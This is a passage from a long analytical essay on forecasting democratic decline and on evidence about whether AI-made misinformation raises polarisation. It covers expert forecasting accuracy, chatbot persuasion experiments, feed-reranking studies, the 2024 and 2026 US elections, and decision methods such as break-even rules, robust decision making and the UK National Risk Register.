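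Pessimism could also affect the data that researchers use to resolve forecasts. Little and Meng have argued that global democracy ratings may have fallen partly because the experts who produce them have become gloomier. If so, some of the declines in V-Dem's data could be exaggerated, and the five-country question could resolve as "yes" even though a country had changed less than its score. Little says his results can't settle this argument, but they do show that experts who rate US democracy lowest also make the most pessimistic and least accurate forecasts.

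In the July survey reported in *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), Bright Line Watch asked 568 political scientists which of four descriptions would best fit the United States in 2032. On average, they gave a 27% chance to unfair elections with weak checks on those in power, and 8% to a system in which voters can't remove their leaders. The total is 35%, whereas Treisman's model, adjusted for recent decline, implies 2.6% over ten years.

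Most of this difference may come from disagreement about the country's current state. In the same survey, 41% of the experts said the country already had unfair elections and weak checks, whereas V-Dem still counts it as an electoral democracy. An expert who thinks democracy has already broken down, and expects no recovery, isn't predicting a breakdown. Correcting her forecast for pessimism would not resolve the disagreement over what counts as a democracy.

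### What specialists add

Specialists were clearly better than generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons. They had given countries that did become nuclear powers within 25 years an average probability of 72%, compared with 52% from generalists. When specialists put a country's chance of going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. Specialists in border disputes and secession were no better than generalists at forecasting those subjects.

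Tetlock and colleagues tentatively attribute the difference to how well scientists understand each subject. Building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, and an expert can learn which countries have the reactors and the motive. Nobody has an equally good theory of why a region secedes. The misinformation scenario seems to resemble secession more than bomb-building. A specialist may be able to predict how cheaply people will make convincing videos in 2030, but be no better than an attentive newspaper reader at predicting how much supporters of rival parties will dislike each other.

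Narrow expertise did help a little in the other studies. In the Forecasting Collaborative's tournaments, teams were more accurate if a member had published research on the measure they were forecasting or had entered forecasting tournaments before. Teams that used past data did slightly better than those that relied on theory or intuition alone, and simple statistical models did slightly better than complicated ones. A team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy, so giving confident experts more weight may not improve a forecast.

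Among Bright Line Watch's experts, scholars of American politics made the best forecasts. Experts from outside political science, or from its smaller subfields, did barely better than if they had answered 50% to every question. People who had completed ten or more of the surveys were more accurate than newcomers, perhaps because they had learned from practice or because careless respondents had dropped out.

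Asking a group improved forecasts more reliably than choosing the right individual. In Tetlock's study, the average of the forecasters' answers scored better than the typical forecaster, and the benefit was largest for forecasts 25 years ahead. This supports collecting many opinions, as Saeri and colleagues did in their Delphi study. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. Bright Line Watch's experts were mostly wrong in the same direction, so their median forecast was still too pessimistic.

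### From short questions to long ones

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was partly an attempt to find out whether people who predict near-term events well are also better at predicting distant ones. From June to October 2022, 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, forecast both near-term events and dangers as distant as 2100. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

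Participants had incentives both to be accurate and to persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither side had changed the other's views much. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate on them overall.

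An official therefore can't use those results to choose between 3% and 0.38%. A clear win for one side would have helped only if people who are good at short-term forecasts are also good at long-term ones, and there is little evidence that they are. In the Forecasting Collaborative, teams that did well in the first tournament tended to do fairly well in the second, but only one of the first tournament's winners won again six months later.

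Tetlock's nuclear specialists kept their lead over forecast periods from 5 to 25 years, but this is weaker evidence that skill lasts than it appears, because the periods overlap. Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998, so a forecaster who had expected this in 1997 was scored as correct at 5, 10 and 25 years for a single judgement. A stricter test would score the later years separately, using only countries that had not yet changed.

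The same forecasters also estimated the risk of nuclear war. In 1997 the specialists gave an average of 11% for the next 25 years, and the others gave 18%. No nuclear war happened, so the specialists scored better. But Tetlock and colleagues couldn't use this result to narrow the estimate for the next 100 years, because the two groups nearly agreed on it, at 40% and 42%.

The specialists' good score also depended on there being no nuclear war. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if one had broken out before 2007, the specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. As long as a rare catastrophe doesn't happen, the people who gave it the lowest probability will look like the best forecasters, even if they were only lucky. Each year that humanity survives, the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast for AI extinction will score better than the experts' 3%, but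 the difference is too small to justify changing one's mind.

Other work by the Forecasting Research Institute only partly avoids this difficulty. In an adversarial collaboration run by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, a concerned group and a sceptical group looked for revealing questions that would be answered by 2030. The answers can show whose expectations about the next few years were right, but not whether those people also understand what happens after 2030. The institute's 2026 survey question about large economies sliding into authoritarianism is closer to the misinformation scenario, but it is too recent to reveal much about the panel's accuracy.

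### A test that would settle it

Tetlock and colleagues think the argument will continue indefinitely unless both sides say in advance what would change their minds. They measure the specialists' advantage by dividing the specialists' average lead by how much that lead varied between questions. For nuclear weapons, the result was 0.4. In a hypothetical bet, sceptics might predict an advantage of 0 beyond five years, give or take 0.1, and optimists might predict 0.2, give or take 0.15. If both predictions followed a bell curve, another result of 0.4 would be about 800 times more likely under the optimists' prediction, and the sceptics could no longer dismiss it as one lucky study.

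A short version of such a test is already under way. Metaculus runs the *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025), a set of 39 questions about possible damage to American democracy in 2025–26 and again in 2027–28. The organisers calculated how often the same events happened from 2021 to 2024 to provide a baseline that doesn't depend on hindsight. They also record the forecasts when Bright Line Watch surveys its experts, so researchers can compare the forecasters with the experts.

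According to Bright Line Watch, 11 of the 37 events still being tracked for 2025–26 had happened by August 2026, including the five that Metaculus forecasters considered most likely. But forecasters had given only a 7% chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post, although a former vice admiral had already filed to run for Congress in January. Two AI forecasting systems correctly identified her candidacy as meeting the criteria. These tournaments evidently measure, in part, how carefully people read the rules and the news, a skill that won't help them forecast events in 2050.

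The index covers one country for four years. To learn about slow change, researchers could ask experts, superforecasters and members of the public to estimate the probability of breakdown in each of V-Dem's 87 democracies, and publish the predictions of a model like Treisman's alongside theirs. If about 2% of democracies break down each year, as they did from 2000 to 2018, there would be around 16 breakdowns in ten years, compared with three new nuclear powers in Tetlock's study. The same people could forecast how coldly each party's supporters will rate the other side in national surveys, with a straight-line trend as the baseline.

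The experts would have to beat the model as well as a flat base rate. Researchers could then take the people who did best in the first two years and score them only on breakdowns in years six to ten. If those people had lost their lead, a good short-term record would be a poor reason to trust someone's long-range forecasts. If they had kept it, the case for asking such people about slow catastrophes would be much stronger than it is now.

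Even this test would take until about 2036, and it couldn't show whether anyone had judged AI's contribution correctly. Researchers could test that kind of judgement sooner by asking experts to predict the results of experiments on AI-made misinformation before the results are published.

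## Does AI-made misinformation increase polarisation?

Most of the large published experiments on AI and political opinion measured persuasion, meaning how far a message or conversation changes someone's view of a policy or candidate. The misinformation scenario depends instead on affective polarisation, which can rise or fall whether or not those views change.

The evidence comes from persuasion experiments, experiments on social media feeds, and elections. Persuasion experiments show how much AI can sway people who give it their full attention. Feed experiments can measure hostility directly while people use a platform more or less as usual, but they have mostly involved posts written by people rather than AI. Election results have many causes, so it is hard to tell how much AI contributed.

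### What a conversation with AI can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest study, in which 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 language models. The model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The typical set-up moved them 9.4 points towards the model's position, and the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved them an estimated 15.9 points.

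Opinions of well-known candidates seem harder to change. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, which had over 2,000 participants, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). However, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and real voters might react differently (Nature Asia, 2025).

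AI also outperforms people who persuade for a living. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, randomly assigned 6,923 people to text conversations with an AI or a human, without telling them which. They compared the effects with those of a chat about a non-political topic:

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
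|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight hours preparing. AI's advantage came mainly from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speeds and message lengths, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

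Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

These figures imply a small effect on a whole country unless such conversations become common. If 5% of adults had one, average opinion would move by about 0.6 points at first, and about 0.1 points of that would remain ten months later. According to the 2025 study, it is unclear whether many people would hold long political discussions with AI without being paid. But hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots every week, sometimes to talk about politics, and some campaigns reportedly use AI to exchange texts with voters.

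Nobody knows what repeated conversations would do. Ten of them would leave a person with a lasting shift of 1.9 points if each one only renewed the same effect, or 19 points if the lasting effects added up.

### Whether false claims persuade better

Persuasion is part of the misinformation scenario only if the claims are false. In the 2025 study, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' 466,769 claims as accurate. The researchers had compared this tool with professional fact-checkers. In the most persuasive set-ups, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

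When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive, which suggests that lying doesn't make a model more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both 2025 studies, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies aren't more compelling than the truth, but a model that has to produce a great many claims starts to run out of accurate ones.

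In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants were also very poor at noticing when their partner was making things up, with a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of false claims and the suspicion of lying. A propagandist therefore gains nothing by making an AI lie when true claims would serve the purpose, but can use false claims with very little loss of persuasiveness when true ones wouldn't.

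### When persuasion reduces polarisation

Suppose one party's supporters rate a policy at 30 out of 100 and the other party's supporters rate it at 70. If a chatbot argues against each group's view and moves everyone 10 points toward the other side, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 20. If each group instead talks to a chatbot that shares its view and moves 10 points further apart from the other, the gap grows to 60.

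The experiments mostly resemble the first case. Lin and colleagues' chatbots moved voters towards the candidate they liked less. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed the AI's position ended up supporting it. Outside experiments, people can choose a chatbot that agrees with them or ask questions that invite agreement, so these results can't show whether ordinary use narrows or widens political divisions.

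AI can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot that responded to the specific evidence they gave. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction persisted two months later. Costello and others have since shown that a model can also convince people of conspiracy theories, so the effect depends on how the model is instructed.

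Commercial chatbots currently seem to counter election conspiracy theories more often than they support them. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots on claims about rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently disputed these claims. But most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

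An older experiment, *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), came closer to measuring hostility. One person in a divisive online conversation was given an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither changed their position on the policy, so an experiment that measured only persuasion would have found no effect.

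### What changes hostility on social media

During the 2020 US election, Meta let academics change what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut the content that 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third for three months. Affective polarisation did not measurably change. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid people to leave one of the platforms for six weeks before the vote. The effect on affective polarisation was again close to zero.

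These results weakened the popular theory that people become hostile because they hear only from their own side. They don't rule out that some content on social media causes hostility. Someone who leaves Facebook stops seeing angry political posts, but also stops seeing family photos and perhaps posts from a friendly neighbour who votes for the other party.

A later experiment varied only how many of the most hostile posts people saw. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a tool that reordered users' feeds on X without the company's help. An AI model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or extreme hostility towards the other party, such as calls for violence. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, the researchers showed some of their 1,256 participants fewer of these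 posts and others more.

Participants then rated the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them about 2 points warmer, and seeing more made them about 2 points colder. The University of Washington's *Study shows feed reordering can lower partisan hostility without removing posts* (2026) reports effects across political affiliations. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that the researchers compared the two-point shift with the change usually seen in the United States over three years.

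That comparison gives the size of the shift but not how long it lasts. If the effect kept building at the rate seen in the ten-day experiment, a year of extra hostile posts would lower someone's rating by about 73 points. No fall of that size has happened, so the effect must level off or fade, but the experiment was too short to show how soon.

Piccardi and colleagues' result is still the best evidence for the second half of this link, from content to hostility. It doesn't establish the first half, because the posts didn't have to be false or written by AI. A post can make people angry without being false, for example by quoting an extremist accurately, and a fabricated story about something like a new bus route probably won't anger them. AI-made misinformation should therefore raise polarisation to the extent that it adds hostile content to what people see. If it only replaces hostile posts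 that people would have written anyway, it may have no effect.

### Effects that pass through a whole society

All these experiments compare treated individuals with others in the same country, so they miss any effect that reaches both groups. Suppose false stories about the other party make readers 1 point colder towards it directly, and make everyone another 4 points colder because politicians, journalists and friends repeat them. Researchers remove the stories from 5,000 people's feeds for a month, but both those people and the comparison group still hear them repeated. The researchers therefore measure an effect of 1 point, although the stories made their readers 5 points colder in total.

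Persuasion experiments can also overstate AI's effect on opinion, because one chatbot argues unopposed. In a real campaign, if both parties used equally persuasive chatbots, much of their influence might cancel out, and people might become wary of all political messages.

Experiments can also miss small effects that could accumulate. Suppose AI-made content makes people 0.2 points colder each month. If their ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a simple experiment would need about 157,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that change. Adjusting for each person's earlier rating might cut the number to about 57,000, still far more than Piccardi and colleagues had. Yet if the monthly effects never faded, they would add up to 24 points in ten years. Most of them would probably fade, as the persuasion effects did, but an experiment lasting a few weeks can't confirm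 that.

### AI in the 2024 and 2026 elections

The expected wave of deceptive, targeted deepfakes "didn't really materialize" in the 2024 US election, Michigan Public (2024) reported. Many experts had feared that a fabricated video would appear on the eve of the vote and spread too fast for anyone to correct it. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the AI content that spread most widely supported stories already in circulation. For example, after Donald Trump and JD Vance falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets, AI-made images of animals in danger spread widely on social media.

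Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world in 2024 and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They also argued that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published before that year's midterms, also described the evidence of real-world manipulation as limited.

American campaigns used far more AI in 2026 than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated advertisements in the 2024 cycle. By the last weekend before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, it had found close to 300 such advertisements and more than $187 million of spending, CNA reports. Both 2026 totals are probably too low. According to the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), researchers found the advertisements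 through news reports, disclaimers and visible signs of AI, so they would have missed any that looked real and carried no label. In October, only 27% of the identified advertisements had a disclaimer, according to NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026).

More than 90% of the money spent on these AI-generated advertisements supported Republicans, many of whom lost. One video showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Muslim candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Another showed James Talarico, a candidate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Both candidates won. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) quotes strategists from both parties who considered the advertisements forgettable or absurd, and a voter who remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake"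 but could not remember any details.

These are reasonable impressions, but nobody measured the effect. The Democrats won by a landslide, as many polls had predicted. Without the advertisements, a Republican who lost by six points might have lost by seven if they had helped him, or by five if they had put voters off. The results are good evidence against a very large effect on votes, but almost no evidence about a small one.

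They are even weaker evidence about polarisation. An advertisement that wins no votes can still convince a candidate's supporters that the other party will say anything. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, told KPBS that AI advertisements were useful for reinforcing a campaign's existing themes. Such reinforcement might barely change an election result, because it works on people who have already decided, but those people are also the most likely to dislike the other side.

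Foreign governments had trouble finding an audience. CNA describes three China-linked groups of accounts on X that got most of their attention from their own circles. A Russian state-backed operation published more than 150,000 posts aimed at elections in several countries. Ahmed reports that Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to create seven fictitious journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them. Most of these stories, though, were about relations between Iran and the United States, not the midterms.

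Several experts think the main damage is to trust in institutions, rather than to election results. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that the bigger threat is a slow loss of this trust, partly because people can dismiss real evidence as fake. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Nate Persily of Stanford says AI is worsening a loss of faith in elite institutions that had already begun.

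They may be right, but their claim needs its own evidence, because a quiet election isn't evidence either way. KPBS reports that 61% of Americans were concerned that deceptive deepfakes had affected the midterms, including 58% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans. These figures measure worry, which could come from the deepfakes or from two years of news coverage about them. To measure lost trust, researchers would have to ask the same people, before and after they encountered AI-made content, how much they trusted their election officials and the other party.

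### How much misinformation matters

Researchers were arguing about the effects of misinformation before AI made it easier to produce. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) thought fears about generative AI were overblown because the internet already contained more falsehoods than people wanted to read. People who look for false stories can find them, and most other people prefer mainstream news. They also doubted that better-quality fakes or personalised messages would make much difference.

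Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, reached a similar conclusion about social media in general. The average user sees little false and inflammatory content, and most of the exposure is among a small fringe who are strongly motivated to seek it out. If those people were already hostile before they read it, the correlation between misinformation and hostility overstates how much hostility misinformation causes.

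The newer experiments support some of this. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that personalising an argument added only about 0.4 points to its effect. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Foreign operations also struggled to get attention in 2026, which fits the view that misinformation is harder to distribute than to produce.

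However, chatbots weaken the argument about demand, because someone who would never visit a conspiracy website may ask a chatbot about an election and trust the answer. The two studies disagree about whether interaction makes AI more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues found no clear benefit, while Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. The Brennan Center's tests suggest that chatbots have so far mostly rejected election conspiracies, but a company could change that with new training or instructions.

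Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think* that sceptics underestimate the harm, citing among other examples the false claim of widespread fraud in the 2020 US election. A claim like that can still do harm when average exposure is low. If a false story makes one person in a thousand willing to threaten election officials, average warmth towards the other party may not change, but a country of 200 million adults will have 200,000 people prepared to do it.

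The example also shows that a falsehood can succeed with little help from AI. A sitting president made the claim, and television channels carried it to millions of people. Although the example is strong evidence that misinformation can endanger a democracy, it is weak evidence that AI will add to the danger.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes what AI might add. A swarm is a large group of AI-run accounts that keep consistent identities, join online communities, coordinate with each other and adjust to people's reactions. Its purpose is to create a false impression of agreement. People often judge what is normal or acceptable by what others seem to believe, so a swarm could influence someone without winning an argument. It could also solve the distribution problem, because the accounts would build a real audience before trying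 to influence it.

That is a serious reason to doubt that the failures of 2024 and 2026 will continue, but it is mostly a forecast. The Russian operation had more than 1,000 automated accounts to boost its posts, and the China-linked groups still attracted few real users. For now, the sceptics have better evidence about average effects, but those who are more worried have identified mechanisms that the experiments were not designed to detect.

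### The range that remains

A rough range for the next ten years can start from Piccardi and colleagues' 2 points. The table's assumptions about how much hostile content AI will add, and how far society will amplify it, are invented. It shows the change in how warmly people rate the other party, compared with a world without AI:

| Assumption | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI filters and assistants remove more hostility than AI-made content adds | 1 point warmer | 1 point warmer |
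| AI-made posts replace hostile posts that people would have written | None | None |
| AI adds half as much hostile content as the experiment did | 1 point colder | 1 point colder |
| The same, and politicians, journalists and friends amplify the effect fivefold | 1 point colder | 5 points colder |

If the usual American trend is 2 points in three years, warmth would fall by nearly 7 points in a decade anyway. An extra point would speed up the decline by about 15%, and an extra 5 points by about 75%. The existing evidence is consistent with any of these rows. It makes a direct effect of 10 or 20 points look unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a large total effect, especially in a country near a tipping point. In the earlier network of links, the forecaster gave a 10% chance that AI would have a large effect on polarisation. She has no good reason to raise that figure, and no study justifies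 cutting it to zero.

The most useful new study would treat whole communities instead of individuals. Researchers could choose 200 towns and, in half of them, move AI-made falsehoods and extreme partisan hostility down the feeds of everyone who agreed to take part. They would do this for two years, including an election, and regularly ask residents how warmly they felt about the other party and how much they trusted election officials. They would also interview people who didn't use the platform. If those people became warmer towards the other party in the treated towns, the effect must have spread through conversation or local news, which experiments on individuals miss.

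Suppose the changes in towns' average ratings over the two years vary for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The study would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 points. That would distinguish a 5-point effect from a 1-point effect if most of the effect appeared within two years.

Piccardi and colleagues have published their tool's code, so researchers could attempt this without a platform's permission. They would need to recruit a large share of each town and identify AI-made content more reliably than chatbots currently can. They would still miss any effect that passes through national politicians, because voters in all 200 towns would hear the same speeches.

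## Do decisions need the probability?

The 200-town study would take more than two years, so a minister who has to set next year's budget can't wait for it. She may not need to, because many decisions depend only on whether a probability is above or below a certain level.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a measure costs *c* and removes a share *e* of the risk of a loss *L*. If the loss has probability *p*, the measure's expected benefit is *p* × *e* × *L*. Someone who cares only about expected costs and benefits should take the measure when the benefit exceeds the cost, which happens when:

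*p* > *c* ÷ (*e* × *L*)

For a programme that costs $1 billion and removes 10% of the risk of a $1 trillion loss, the break-even probability is:

$1 billion ÷ (0.1 × $1 trillion) = 1%

If one panel puts the risk at 8% and another at 32%, the minister can approve this programme without deciding which panel to believe. She needs a better estimate only if the plausible values lie on both sides of 1%.

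The minister also has to use the probability of the harm that the measure would prevent. In the earlier table of hazards, a country with a yearly hazard of 0.26% had a ten-year risk of 3.1% to 7.5% with AI, of which 0.5 to 5 percentage points were attributable to AI. For a programme that protects election offices against anyone who tries to overturn a result, she should use the whole risk, which is above 1% across the range. For a programme that only detects AI-made videos, she should use just the part attributable to AI, which could be above or below 1%.

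The share *e* may be even harder to estimate than the probability. Nobody has measured how much a course in spotting fake videos reduces the chance of democratic breakdown. If *e* is 1% instead of 10%, the break-even probability rises from 1% to 10%. If *e* is 0.1%, the programme breaks even only if breakdown is certain.

### Putting a price on democracy

The loss of a working democracy has no agreed price. An economist might start with income. If autocracy made a country with a $3 trillion economy 5% poorer for 20 years, the loss would be about $3 trillion. But people also value being able to vote out a government and criticise it safely. If 50 million adults each valued this at $2,000, it would be worth $100 billion in total, and if they each valued it at $200,000, it would be worth $10 trillion. For the $1 billion programme, the break-even probability varies as follows:

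| Value of the loss | If the programme removes 10% of the risk | If it removes 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10% | 100% |
| $1 trillion | 1% | 10% |
| $10 trillion | 0.1% | 1% |
| $100 trillion | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Two ministers could both accept the ten-year risk of 2.6% that Treisman's model gives after adjusting for recent decline, and still disagree about the programme. If the programme would cut that risk by 10%, the minister who values democracy at $1 trillion should approve it, and the one who values it at $100 billion should not. More forecasting wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because it is about the value of democracy.

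Treating democracy as priceless makes the break-even probability zero. That would justify almost any spending, but not necessarily a measure that endangers democracy itself. Suppose a law against false political content cuts a 1% risk of democratic breakdown by a tenth, or 0.1 percentage points. If the law also gives a future government a means of silencing its opponents, and this adds 0.1 points, the total risk is unchanged and the law has no benefit, however highly anyone values democracy.

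A minister also doesn't need the price or the probability to compare two measures against the same danger. If one costs $1 billion and removes 10% of the risk, and another costs $200 million and removes 4%, the second removes twice as much risk per dollar. She would still need *p* and *L* to decide whether to fund either measure instead of a hospital.

### Testing policies against many futures

Robust decision making is a method for choosing a policy when people can't agree on the probabilities. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed it for long-range problems such as supplying water in a changing climate. It has four main steps:

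1. Decision-makers list the policies they might adopt and say what would count as failure.
2. Analysts use a computer model to run each policy through many futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. They find the conditions in which each policy fails.
4. They improve the policies, run them again, and look for one that fails in few futures or does little harm when it fails.

The earlier model of falling trust, in which *b* is the strength of the feedback, is simple enough to show the method. Suppose a government wants trust to fall by no more than 30 points in 20 years and is considering two policies.

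The first makes platforms remove AI-made falsehoods, which cuts the direct loss from one point a year to half a point. If the public sees the removals as censorship, however, distrust feeds on itself more strongly and *b* rises by 0.05. The second policy pays for paper ballots, public recounts and local reporters. It leaves the falsehoods online but gives people something they can check, which lowers *b* by 0.05. All these effects are invented. The model then gives these losses of trust after 20 years, in points:

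| Policy | *b* = −0.05 | *b* = 0 | *b* = 0.05 | *b* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 13 | 20 | 33 | 57 |
| Remove falsehoods, and the public accepts it | 6 | 10 | 17 | 29 |
| Remove falsehoods, and the public sees censorship | 10 | 17 | 29 | 51 |
| Ballots and reporters | 9 | 13 | 20 | 33 |

Each value of *b* can occur with either public reaction, which gives eight futures. Removing falsehoods fails in one of them, where feedback is strongest and people see removal as censorship. Ballots and reporters fail in two, because the loss under the strongest feedback is 33 points however people would have reacted to removals. Removal is therefore the better policy by number of failures.

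But removal does much worse when it fails. Analysts often compare policies by regret, which is how much worse a policy turns out than the best available one in the same future. Choosing ballots and reporters would never leave a government more than about 4 points behind the alternative, while choosing removal could leave it 18 points behind, so a cautious government might prefer ballots and reporters.

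Doing both from the start keeps the loss below 30 points in all eight futures. It would cost more and restrict speech, and the satirist whose video disappeared could still object that she had harmed nobody. The model only shows what the government would gain in return, and can't resolve her objection.

A real study would use thousands of futures and vary many more assumptions, such as who spreads the falsehoods and whether a future government abuses its powers. Since nobody has a well-tested model of how a society loses trust, a larger study could be just as wrong as this one. The larger study's main use would be to show officials which assumptions a policy depends on.

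### Whether the probabilities come back

A Bayesian would object that the analysts still used probabilities but didn't state them. They left out futures in which *b* is 0.5, presumably because they thought them too unlikely. If they had also left out the futures in which *b* is 0.10, neither policy would have failed. When they counted failures, they gave all eight futures equal weight, as if each had a probability of 12.5%.

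Comparing regrets avoids these weights but makes the choice depend on the most extreme futures. A single far-fetched future in which paper ballots caused a disaster could reverse the recommendation. Someone therefore has to decide which futures to consider, much as Plausibility in evidence theory depends on which outcomes the evidence has not ruled out.

Defenders can reply that this judgement is easier than choosing a probability. People who disagree about whether strong feedback has a 2% or a 20% chance can agree to include it. Analysts can also bring in probabilities at the end, by working out which probabilities would favour one policy over another.

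With the strongest feedback, trust falls 29 points under removal if people accept it and 51 if they don't, compared with 33 under ballots and reporters. A government that wants the lowest average loss should therefore choose ballots and reporters if the chance of a censorship backlash is above about 20%. With the weakest feedback, the threshold is about 66%. Officials can learn something about the chance of a backlash from opinion polls and from countries that have tried similar laws, so it is a much better thing for them to estimate than the probability of democratic collapse.

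The reply succeeds when one policy does well in almost every scenario, or when the break-even chance is far from anyone's estimate. If officials thought the chance of a backlash was between 10% and 40%, they would again be arguing about a probability, though one they could investigate.

### National risk registers

Governments have had to choose between these approaches in their own lists of national dangers. The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment, and the 2026 edition covers 95 risks, from floods to terrorist attacks. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk, meaning the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They rate its impact from 1 to 5 and put its likelihood in one of five bands:

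| Score | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

The bands cover the next two years for malicious risks such as cyberattacks, which can change quickly, and five years for other risks. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, for example, has a likelihood of 5% to 25% and the highest impact score.

Verbal labels can mislead even when they accompany numbers. The guide calls the pandemic's 5% to 25% probability "High", while Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports the same band for a cyberattack on data centres with the label "highly unlikely". A reader who saw only the labels would think the pandemic was much more likely than the cyberattack.

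The bands suit sudden events, which the government calls acute risks. It leaves out of the register chronic risks, which are long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. The Cabinet Office, which is responsible for the register, said in the 2023 edition that leaving them out made it easier for emergency planners to use.

Short time frames would also make some slow risks look trivial. In the earlier example of gradual disempowerment, the yearly hazard kept growing, and the chance of breakdown over 30 years was 58%. But the chance was only 0.15% over the first two years, which would put the risk in the lowest band, and 0.5% over the first five, which would put it in the second lowest.

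In July 2025 the UK Government published the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a separate assessment of 26 chronic risks, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance, and disinformation and misinformation. It gave none of them a likelihood score, on the grounds that such risks are systemic and enduring, which makes "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments less effective". Officials instead reviewed the evidence, held workshops about possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another.

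The entry on disinformation reports that the share of people in the UK who trust the news fell from 51% in 2015 to 33% in 2023. It suggests that in the near future, AI could make convincing falsehoods easier to create, and people might rely more on sources they already trust. In the longer term, people might withdraw from democratic processes, or better media literacy might increase their trust in factual reporting. The analysis doesn't indicate which of these opposite outcomes is more likely.

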